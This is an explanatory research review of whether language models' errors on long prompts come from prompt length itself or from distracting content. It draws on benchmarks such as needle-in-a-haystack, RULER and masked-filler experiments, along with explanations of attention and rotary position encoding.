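# Input length versus distracting content as causes of language model errors on long prompts

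## What changes when a prompt gets longer

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, computing each new piece from the text before it. The text that a user or another program gives the model is the prompt. It can be a single question, or a whole contract or a year of e-mails followed by a question. Models make more mistakes on long prompts than on short ones, even on questions they answer easily when the prompt contains little else.

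Language models may make errors on longer prompts because of the length itself or because of what the extra text contains, such as passages that resemble the relevant one. If distracting passages cause the errors, a user can remove them and keep the rest of the prompt, but if length is the cause, only a shorter prompt will help.

### Tokens, positions and attention

A model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and prompt length is measured in tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, and it has grown fast. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) puts the windows of earlier models at 512 to 2,048 tokens and the largest at the time at 100,000. The documentation for two models of September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives windows of 1,050,000 and 1 million tokens. The size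 of the window does not show how accurately a model answers prompts near that limit.

Every token also has a position number, counted from the start of the prompt. A model needs some signal of order to reliably tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The numbers determine how far apart two tokens are, and models have had less training on large distances. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that short sequences are typically more common than long ones in training data. Developers can extend a model's position signal to cover longer prompts, but this makes the model somewhat less precise about where each token is.

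Attention is the step that connects tokens to one another. For each new token, the model scores how relevant every earlier token is. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the tokens' shares of attention are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token is added with a score of 0, the first token's share falls from 0.67 to 0.61. If the fourth token scores 2, the first token's share falls to 0.40, even though its own score is still 2. Any added token lowers the right token's share, and one that scores as high as the right token lowers it far more. Anthropic describes models as having an "attention budget". A real model runs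 this calculation many times in parallel and in successive layers, and training can push the right token's score so far above the rest that thousands of weak tokens barely reduce its share. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real model.

### Finding the evidence and using it

To answer a question from a long prompt, a model has to find the evidence, which is the part of the prompt the answer depends on. Then it has to use that evidence, for example by doing a sum, combining two facts or choosing between options. Researchers call the first step retrieval. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to mean attending to specific text in the prompt and reciting it, without a search engine. The two steps can fail separately. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell as prompts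 got longer, even when models could recite the evidence word for word.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long documents, provides a more everyday case. It compares a model's score when given only the pages that hold the answer with its score when given pages picked by a search step. When the top three retrieved pages included every page needed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Under the same condition, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points. There were few extra pages, so their length is not the first cause I would suspect, but the comparison cannot rule it out. It is also debatable whether taking a wrong number from the right page is a failure to use the evidence or a failure to find it within the page.

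A plain accuracy score hides all of this. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, therefore puts the same question to a model under four conditions: with no evidence, with the evidence alone, with the full prompt, and with a selection of retrieved passages. The share of the evidence's benefit that survives in condition *c* is

R = (S_c − S_none) / (S_alone − S_none)

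where each S is a score, S_none the one without evidence and S_alone the one with nothing but the evidence. Suppose two models both score 0.60 on the full prompt and 0.90 on the evidence alone. Without evidence, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, because the second already knows many of the answers. The first model has kept 63% of what the evidence could give it, and the second only 25%, at identical accuracy. The ratio has no meaning where the evidence alone brings no gain, and it does not reveal which step went wrong. Xia lists several candidates, among them missing a part of the evidence, choosing a distractor (a passage that resembles the evidence or fits the topic but does not answer the question), and turning the right passage into the wrong answer.

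### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The best-known test of long prompts is Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), an open-source program. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about other things, the haystack, and asks the model about that sentence. Repeating this with longer haystacks and with the needle at different depths shows the lengths and depths at which the model succeeds. The test is easy to build at any length, but it now separates few models, and *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the plain version as largely saturated.

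A near-perfect score on the needle-in-a-haystack test shows little about whether a model can use what it finds, because the model has to do little more than copy the needle. Finding the needle is also easy. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, points out that the question usually repeats words from the needle, so matching words is enough. A stricter test called NoLiMa removes that help. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

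The needle also tends to differ abruptly from the text around it, as when a sentence about a "special magic number" appears in the middle of an essay. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that this break is itself a strong signal to keep the sentence. All 24 model configurations in that work scored between 99.4% and 100% on a simple needle test of about 500 tokens, although some did worse on the work's own recall task.

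*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 models on the plain needle test and on a wider set of tasks, which included following a chain of variables (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and so on) and listing the most common words in the prompt. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but nearly all had scores on the wider set that fell sharply as prompts grew. Every model had a claimed context window of at least 32,000 tokens, yet at that length only half beat the modest score that the small model Llama2-7B achieved on prompts of 4,000 tokens.

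### How the question arose

The earliest of the well-known results came from short prompts. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that models of the day could solve and added one sentence irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age now (24). The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with the age of Claire's father at that time.

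Given a worked example of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 95.0% on the original problems and 72.4% with the irrelevant sentence added. It answered every variant correctly for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised the overall score to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. These models are long obsolete, and the figures are only of historical interest. The design is still useful because one sentence adds so few tokens that length can hardly explain the drop in accuracy.

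Later in 2023, Liu and colleagues tested models on longer prompts. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which answered the question. Models did best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With the right passage in the middle of 20 or 30, its lowest scores were below what it scored with no passages.

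A search system had chosen the other passages in this experiment for their closeness to the question, so longer prompts also contained more distractors, and the results cannot separate the effect of length from that of distractors. The pattern also has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured text near the end, and that in long prompts they often used information in the middle better than information at the start. Chroma tested 2025 models with the needle in 11 different positions and saw no notable difference between positions.

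The term "context rot" dates from June 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted the Hacker News comment that coined it. The commenter wrote that output quality falls as the context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends", and added that with Gemini 2.5 even good context began to rot at around 100,000 tokens. The commenter thus mentioned both length and distracting content, whereas Anthropic later defined the term by the number of tokens alone.

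### What else changes with the token count

Adding text raises the token count and nearly always changes something else at the same time.

- The distance from the evidence to the question grows whenever the new text goes between them.
- The place of the evidence shifts. Text added after it leaves it near the start of the prompt, and text added before it pushes it towards the end.
- The number of similar passages rises if the tester lengthens the prompt with search results or with more records of the same kind.
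- The subject matter changes if the added text is about something else. Chroma keeps such irrelevant content apart from distractors, which share the topic of the needle.
- The task itself can get harder. In the common-words task of Hsieh and colleagues, a longer prompt contains more uncommon words, so the model has more to count. Chroma makes the same complaint about Graphwalks, a test in which a longer prompt means a larger network to search.

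An experiment that changes several of these factors at once can show that models do worse on long prompts, but researchers have to hold most of the factors constant to find out why.

### One question in five versions

In this example, the evidence is "Mara's bakery baked 40 loaves on Monday and sold 26 of them that day." The question is how many of those loaves were left, and the answer is 14. The bakery is invented, so no model can know the answer from training, and the model has to subtract after finding the sentence. In every version of the prompt, the evidence comes first and the question last. Versions 2 to 5 are all the same length, say 10,000 tokens.

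| Version | Between evidence and question | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare | Nothing | – | The starting point: can the model do the task at all? |
| 2. Neutral padding | Blank space | Version 1 | Token count and distance, with almost no content |
| 3. Irrelevant text | An article about coral reefs | Version 2 | Meaningful content on another subject |
| 4. Distractors | The same article, with two sentences swapped for "Mara's bakery baked 55 loaves on Tuesday and sold 31 of them that day" and "Tom's bakery baked 38 loaves on Monday and sold 20 of them that day" | Version 3 | Resemblance to the evidence |
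| 5. Conflicting statement | As in version 4, with the sentence about Tom swapped for "Mara's bakery had 10 of Monday's loaves left" | Version 4 | A rival answer to the very question asked |

Version 2 still differs from version 1 in two ways, because the padding adds tokens and moves the question away from the evidence. Putting the padding before the evidence would keep the distance short, but the evidence would no longer come first. The experimenter can instead mask the padding, which hides it from the model's attention, and leave the other tokens' position numbers unchanged, so that only the added distance remains.

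The loss could be small or even negative from version 2 to version 3, and also in the step to version 4. Related text sometimes helps. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a model had to continue the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top candidates included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia moved them towards "Spanish", although it gave no evidence about Argentina. For most of the models in that work, irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the right answer. Treating all added text as noise would average out these different effects.

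A shorter variant of version 4 leaves out the article and puts the two distractors right beside the evidence, which is close to what Shi and colleagues did. Comparing it with versions 1, 3 and 4 would show whether the effects of length and distractors simply add up. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model scores 98% on the bare question, 93% with distractors in a short prompt and 94% with the article alone. If the two losses added up, version 4 would score 89%. A score of 75% would mean that distractors do more harm in a long prompt than in a short one, and that neither cause alone accounts for the errors.

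Wrong answers also help identify the cause of an error. In version 4, an answer of 24 comes from Tuesday's sales and 18 from Tom's bakery, while 9 would mean that the model subtracted Tuesday's 31 loaves from Monday's 40. Version 2 has no other numbers for the model to use by mistake, so a wrong answer there needs a different explanation.

Version 5 cannot be scored until its instructions state which source to trust. The prompt now supports both 14 and 10, so a model that answers 10 has in one sense read it correctly. Without that instruction, the test measures which of the two statements the model follows, and measured accuracy may fall from version 4 to version 5 without any loss of ability.

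## Accuracy loss when the model can recite all the evidence

The obvious explanation for a wrong answer on a long prompt is that the model failed to find the evidence. To rule this out, an experimenter has to lengthen the prompt without making the task harder, then check that the model can still find the evidence. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) lengthened prompts this way in *Same Task, More Tokens*, and Du and colleagues added the check a year later.

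### The same question with more padding

Levy and colleagues wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each require two separate facts to answer. One question asks whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton, given that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph without adding information, producing prompts of about 250 tokens.

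The experimenters then lengthened the prompts to up to 3,000 tokens. The padding was more copies of the same two paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type (excluding any that mentioned the same people or things), or a passage from a book. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 0.92 on the shortest prompts to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens. Random guessing would score 0.50, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

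The copied paragraphs are the most informative padding because they repeat the two facts throughout the prompt and add nothing distracting. Accuracy still fell as the number of copies grew, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding. Book passages mostly lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from similar questions did. The experimenters had expected the opposite, which Shi and colleagues had found when adding single sentences.

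Some errors may still have come from failing to find the facts. When told to reason step by step, models left a key fact out of their written reasoning more often as the prompt grew, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when a fact was missing. Some models also shifted towards answering "false", gave the answer before the reasoning, or replied that the text lacked enough information. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for most models, but the benefit grew with length only for GPT-4.

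### How Du and colleagues measured recitation

Du and colleagues built every prompt in the same order: evidence, filler, question. They kept the evidence in one piece and put it at the very start, where earlier work suggested that models find it most easily. They split problems from four tasks in this way:

- **VarSum**, their own task, gives the values of 50 variables as evidence and asks for the sum of three of them.
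- **GSM8K** consists of school arithmetic problems. The evidence is the description of the problem together with worked reasoning steps, and the specific question comes after the filler.
- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The description comes first, and the question and its four options come last.
- **HumanEval** consists of 164 programming problems. The evidence defines and describes a function, and the question is the instruction to write it.

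Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3, were tested under the full set of conditions. Their claimed context windows are 128,000 and 32,000 tokens, respectively. Each model was asked to solve the problem in one run and to copy out the evidence and the question word for word in another. A copy with any difference from the original scored zero.

The first filler was a set of Paul Graham's essays, which Kamradt had also used as a haystack. With MMLU prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. That is about 242 more wrong answers, far more than the 30 failed recitations could explain. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Llama lost almost two thirds of its lead over guessing.

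### Essays, blank space and hidden text

The essays might have distracted the model even if it could recite the evidence, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace, which has almost no content. In a stricter version, they masked the filler so that it only added distance between the evidence and the question. In a further experiment, they put the whitespace before the evidence so that the evidence was right beside the question.

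The table gives the results at 30,000 tokens. The last four columns are losses in percentage points against the same task without filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Recited exactly, with essays (%) | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace first, evidence beside question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 89.0 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
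| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 97.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 89.2 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | 99.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 84.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 68.5 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 91.0 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title fits some rows better than others. Mistral could recite only 68.5% of the MMLU problems at this length, so failure to find the evidence may well explain part of its accuracy loss there. Besides Llama on MMLU, the clearest case of accuracy loss despite successful retrieval is Mistral on VarSum, where the model recited 99% of the lists without a mistake but got 2% of the sums right.

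Llama's accuracy on MMLU falls by between 19.4 and 24.2 points in all four conditions, so the loss hardly depends on the filler. Neither the content of the essays nor the distance between evidence and question can account for most of it. The most likely cause is length, or something that comes with length.

On VarSum, by contrast, Llama lost 85 points at 30,000 tokens with essays and 48 with whitespace. At 7,500 tokens it lost 59 points with essays and 8 with whitespace, so most of the loss at that length came from the essays' content, even though it had nothing to do with adding up variables. The distance between the evidence and the question also mattered, because moving the whitespace in front of the evidence cut the loss at 30,000 tokens from 48 points to 20.

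With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points for every model and task, and by 50 points for Llama on two tasks. On VarSum, Llama lost 70 points at 26,250 masked tokens, more than at 30,000. Losses were larger with masking than with whitespace in five of the eight rows, and larger than with the essays for Llama on GSM8K and HumanEval. If masking only removed the remaining distraction, losses should have been smaller than with whitespace, so masking seems to add a difficulty of its own. Researchers disagree about whether it is a fair test of length.

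The condition with the evidence beside the question is the closest to ordinary use, such as asking a self-contained question at the end of a long chat. Accuracy in this condition fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The losses did not grow steadily with length. On VarSum, Mistral scored 3 points higher with 18,750 tokens of whitespace than with none, but 17 points lower with 30,000.

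I would not read much into single cells of this table, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K without any filler varies from 64.2% to 70.6% across their experiments. The often-quoted minimum loss of 7.9 points is 13 of HumanEval's 164 problems, which could be chance. For Llama on HumanEval with whitespace, the paper's text reports a loss of 19.4 points, but its detailed results show 31.7. The abstract's range of 13.9% to 85% also leaves out Llama's loss of 12.3 points on GSM8K with essays at 30,000 tokens. The evidence that accuracy falls is much stronger than the evidence for how far it falls. With masked filler, both models scored below their baseline on every task at 3,750, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

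### Uneven results on closed models

Du and colleagues also gave the whitespace prompts to three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude. GPT-4o solved every VarSum problem at every length. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, it lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Its GSM8K loss was the same at 7,500 tokens.

Gemini 2.0 scored higher on GSM8K with padding than without, by 8.6 points at 15,000 tokens and 6.2 at 30,000. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000. On neither task does accuracy appear to fall steadily with length. Gemini also had a perfect score on VarSum at every length tested, but a task this easy for a model cannot show a small loss of ability.

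Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell 67.6 points, from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so Claude must often have done something other than choose a wrong option by mistake. It may have refused, or replied in a form that the scoring did not accept. The prompt asked for only the option number, and the same model lost only 6.0 points on GSM8K. A user would not have received the right answer, but the drop is weak evidence that the model could no longer work it out.

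The rest of the Claude results need care. In the preprint, Du and colleagues call the model Claude-3.5 in one place and Claude-3.7-Sonnet in another. Its VarSum scores are also identical to its HumanEval scores at every length, starting from 90.2%. The VarSum row is probably a copying error and should not count as a result, because all the other VarSum scores are whole percentages, and solving 148 of the 164 HumanEval problems would give 90.2%.

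Du and colleagues did not measure recitation on the three closed models, because these models sometimes refused to recite evidence from a long input. The claim that accuracy falls despite perfect retrieval therefore rests only on results from the two small open models.

### Being able to recite the evidence and using it

Even for those two models, a high recitation score shows only that the model can copy out the evidence when told to, which is less than the title suggests. Du and colleagues measured recitation and problem solving in separate runs with different prompts, so the model may not have taken in the same evidence while solving the problem.

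The two prompts differ most for MMLU. The solving prompt called for only the number of the right option and ended with the words "The correct option is", so the model had to answer immediately. The recitation prompt had it copy the problem first. Copying is also simpler, because once the model has written a few words, it can find the next one by locating those words in the prompt. To choose an option immediately, it has to interpret the whole passage in a single step.

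The recitation prompts also included an instruction to answer the question after copying the evidence, so the same runs could have provided a more direct test. If a model copies the evidence perfectly and then answers incorrectly, it must have found the evidence. However, Du and colleagues report only the recitation scores from those runs. Their proposed remedy is to have the model solve the problem from the recited evidence in a new, short prompt. This does not settle the question either, because it also changes the input length.

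One example in the paper comes close to the direct test. The problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46, and it asks for x3. Without padding, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2. The model had found the evidence and then failed to use it, though a single example cannot show how often this happens.

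The masked prompts also suggest that the model fails to use evidence rather than to find it, since it had no other passage to attend to. Levy and colleagues' prompts containing only copies of the two key paragraphs support the same conclusion. However, they also found that models left key facts out of their reasoning more often in long prompts, which suggests a failure to find evidence. Xia found that evidence which was often sufficient on its own lost much of its benefit inside a long prompt, but that comparison doesn't separate finding evidence from using it. Both kinds of failure probably occur, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes for the same model on the same problems.

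Newer models write long reasoning before they answer, so the gap between what they can recite and what they do recite may be narrower. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of this reasoning repeats the prompt word for word on arithmetic problems with prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. As prompts grew, the share of three-word sequences in the reasoning that also appear in the prompt rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude, the model that copied least. These models do recite while solving, but the overlap could come from the evidence or from the material around it, so more copying need not mean better use of the evidence.

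### Whether the effect has shrunk

Du and colleagues' models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several later experiments bear on whether newer ones behave the same way. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masked MMLU test on 1,000 questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The original result therefore does not depend on one laboratory's code or one model family. But both models are small and as old as the first two, so the replication cannot show whether newer models behave the same way. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports a decline similar to Du and colleagues' when irrelevant text surrounds unchanged evidence, but that text has content of its own, so the decline could come from content as well as length.

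Models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoid the accuracy loss in Levy and colleagues' test. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and two Phi-4 reasoning models stay accurate on the longer versions of its questions, while the conventional models Phi-4 and GPT-4o do less well. However, the questions are easy, and the longest prompts have only 3,000 tokens.

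In a harder test, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (*Reasoning Shift*, 2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of complete problems, so the evidence stayed beside the question. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the problems alone, then with the plays in front of them.

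| Model | Olympiad problems, accuracy (%) | Olympiad problems, reasoning tokens | Science questions, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 |

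Most of these losses are far smaller than those of the 2024 open models, even though the problems are much harder. Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy on the science questions, while gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points. In a closer analysis of Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b on 30 olympiad problems, accuracy dropped mainly on the problems the models already found medium or hard, so a benchmark of easy questions could miss the drop.

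The models seem to have lost accuracy because they stopped reasoning sooner. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning and found no sign that the models had misunderstood the problem or mixed it up with the Shakespeare text. The models mostly remarked that the text was irrelevant and moved on. In tests with Qwen3-32B on easier mathematics problems, adding the plays shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it, where a model would normally check its work, by 36.1%.

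To test whether the added text caused the model to stop checking early, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue from there. Continuing from the same partial reasoning, the model ended within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt had no added text, and in 46% when it had 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

In another test, the researchers added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that models had produced with the plays in the prompt. Gemma 4's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when they were removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Retrieval can hardly explain that difference, because the prompt contained the problem and a finished attempt both times. Too little checking doesn't explain all of the accuracy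 loss either. After extra training on prompts with irrelevant text, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reasoned for almost as long with 32,000 tokens of such text as without it, but it still scored 93.8% with the text and 96.1% without it.

Item length mattered little in a test that asked models to process many items in one prompt, for example to count the positive reviews in a list. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) added repeated, meaningless sentences to each item, raising the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates stayed broadly similar, but they collapsed when the prompt contained more items. The open and smaller closed models in this comparison had some help, since labels in the prompt marked the extra sentences as irrelevant.

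The effect is therefore much smaller in most of the newer models tested, and Gemini 3 Flash did not show it at all on the science questions. Open reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 still show it on hard problems. Unlike Du and colleagues' experiments, none of the newer ones pairs recitation with problem solving, so the remaining losses could come from failing to find the evidence or from failing to solve the problem with it. Rodionov and colleagues' results make the first explanation unlikely in their experiments.

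## What neutral padding costs, and which padding is a fair test

The losses that Du and colleagues found with whitespace and masked filler are the main evidence that length alone hurts performance. The strength of that evidence depends on the filler. A test of length needs padding that changes nothing about a prompt except its number of tokens, and probably no padding does exactly that. Visible tokens always have some content, even if only blanks, and masked tokens leave a gap in the position numbers.

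An imperfect filler is still useful, because its side effects usually add to the loss. If a filler lowers a model's score by 20 points, length could account for all of the drop or none of it. If the score doesn't drop, that much length is harmless, unless the filler happens to help the model as much as the length hurts it. The smallest loss that any visible filler produces is therefore the best available upper limit on the loss from length.

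Whitespace may not be neutral padding, because ordinary training text rarely contains thousands of blanks in a row and a model may react to them differently than it does to prose. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that long runs of one repeated token draw abnormally high attention in Llama and Mistral models, much as the first token of a prompt does. The paper tested repeated words rather than blanks, so its finding gives reason to suspect whitespace padding but doesn't yet explain the losses seen with it.

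### What masking leaves behind

Masked filler cannot distract a model, but it still takes up position numbers. The effect depends on how the model uses these numbers.

The Llama and Qwen families use rotary position encoding. To score how relevant an earlier token is to the current one, a model compares two lists of numbers, a query for the current token and a key for the earlier one. Rotary encoding splits each list into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before the comparison, it turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The turn changes the arrow's direction but not its length, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out. One pair then contributes

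|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before turning, m and n are the positions of the current and the earlier token, and θ is the angle per position. The positions appear only as their difference. The model therefore responds to the distance between two tokens, not to where in the prompt they stand.

Each pair has its own θ, so some parts of the lists react to small changes in distance and others only to large ones. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows this effect in a plot. Suppose a slow pair turns by 0.0001 radians per position and its two arrows start out pointing the same way. At a distance of 200 tokens they are still almost aligned, and the pair adds nearly its full amount to the score. At 30,000 tokens they are 3 radians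 apart, close to half a turn, and the pair subtracts almost as much as it added at 200. A model has to learn to handle such angles during training.

Masked filler between the evidence and the question changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of it. The model attends to no more tokens than it did in the short prompt, so adding 30,000 masked tokens in effect just skips 30,000 position numbers. Liu repeated the masked test by deleting the filler and raising the later position numbers by the number of tokens deleted, and confirmed on Llama that this matched explicit masking.

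When visible whitespace is placed before the evidence, the evidence and the question stay side by side, so distance between them cannot explain the losses that Du and colleagues found in that condition. The blanks themselves must be responsible, either because there are so many of them or because they are whitespace.

### Distances that models rarely meet in training

*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each distance between tokens occurs in training text, to measure how much less training models get on long distances than on short ones. In a text of L tokens, a distance of i occurs L − i times, so in a full 2,048-token window, a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and the longest distance occurs once. Even if every training text filled the window, distances of 1,024 or more would make up only about 25% of the total, and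 distances of 1,536 or more about 6%. Many texts are shorter, and in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text, the shares are below 20% and 5%.

Positions that rarely appear in training examples have little influence on what a model learns. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives an upper limit on how far training can change the attention a model gives to a position. The limit is proportional to how often that position contributes to training.

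An and colleagues checked the effect by training two small models from scratch, one with a window of about 2,000 tokens and the other with about 4,000. They hid four numbers in a long text and counted a prompt length as manageable if the model could find at least two. The model with the longer window could manage 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about 1 trillion to reach the same length. But by the time either model could manage 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. The number of times a distance had occurred in training was a better predictor of the ability than the size of the window or the amount of training text.

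They then changed the distances in finished models without further training. Their method replaces the rarest distances with common ones. In a prompt of nine tokens, the distances from the last token normally run from 8 down to 0. The method first renumbers these as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, then adds a small constant to the shifted distances so that the nearest tokens remain the nearest. On prompts as long as each model's training window, the average score of seven open models on the four-number test rose from 67.8% to 85.7%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.0% to 95.2%.

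The change didn't alter the prompts' text or number of tokens. So a good part of the accuracy these models lost on very long prompts came from badly learned distances between tokens, which better training could in principle repair. But the gains were uneven. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B already scored at least 98% and had little room to improve, and on a broader set of long-prompt tasks Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 46.4 to 52.5.

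Du and colleagues link their masked losses to this bias in training, but rare distances alone don't explain those losses well. In An and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B had trouble mainly at distances above 90,000 tokens, whereas in the masked test it had already lost 11.3 points on MMLU with a gap of 3,750. A model trained for 128,000-token prompts has seen distances of 3,750 very often, but in ordinary text there is always text in between.

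### The same filler, visible and hidden

Liu tested this directly by comparing masked filler with the same filler left visible. Each prompt contains one statement that serves as the evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821.", and ends by asking for the code of the river. The river is the key and the four-digit number is its value. The evidence can appear at any depth in the prompt, but Liu kept it in the same place across all versions of a given trial. One version contains only the evidence and the question. The others add filler to reach a fixed length, and this filler is either neutral, masked or made up of competing statements about other codes.

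The neutral filler consists of random numbers, random words or one sentence repeated many times. None of these closely resembles ordinary prose, so some of the doubts about whitespace apply to them too. The model might even confuse random numbers with the answer, which is also a number. But the neutral filler did no harm, so these objections don't matter here.

Visible neutral filler did almost no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 32,000 tokens, its accuracy was 96% to 99% with the three kinds of neutral filler visible and 48% to 54% with the same filler masked. For random numbers, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points.

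Accuracy can hide small losses on a task this easy, so Liu also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct number. The loss is

Δ = ln(p_short / p_long)

where p_short is the probability in the short prompt and p_long the probability in the padded one. A loss of 0 means no change. With random numbers as visible filler, the median loss at 32,000 tokens was 0.004, which means that the probability fell by about 0.4%. With the numbers masked, the median loss was 1.20, which leaves only 30% of the original probability. At every length from 8,000 tokens up, the median loss with visible neutral filler stayed at or below 0.006.

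The evidence is equally far from the question whether the filler is visible or masked, so distance alone cannot account for the 46 points. Neither can the number of tokens, since the model attends to far fewer of them when the filler is masked. The remaining possible cause is the gap that masking leaves between the tokens the model can attend to. A user who puts a long report between a fact and a question creates the distance but not the gap, so the masked result is weak evidence of what that user should expect.

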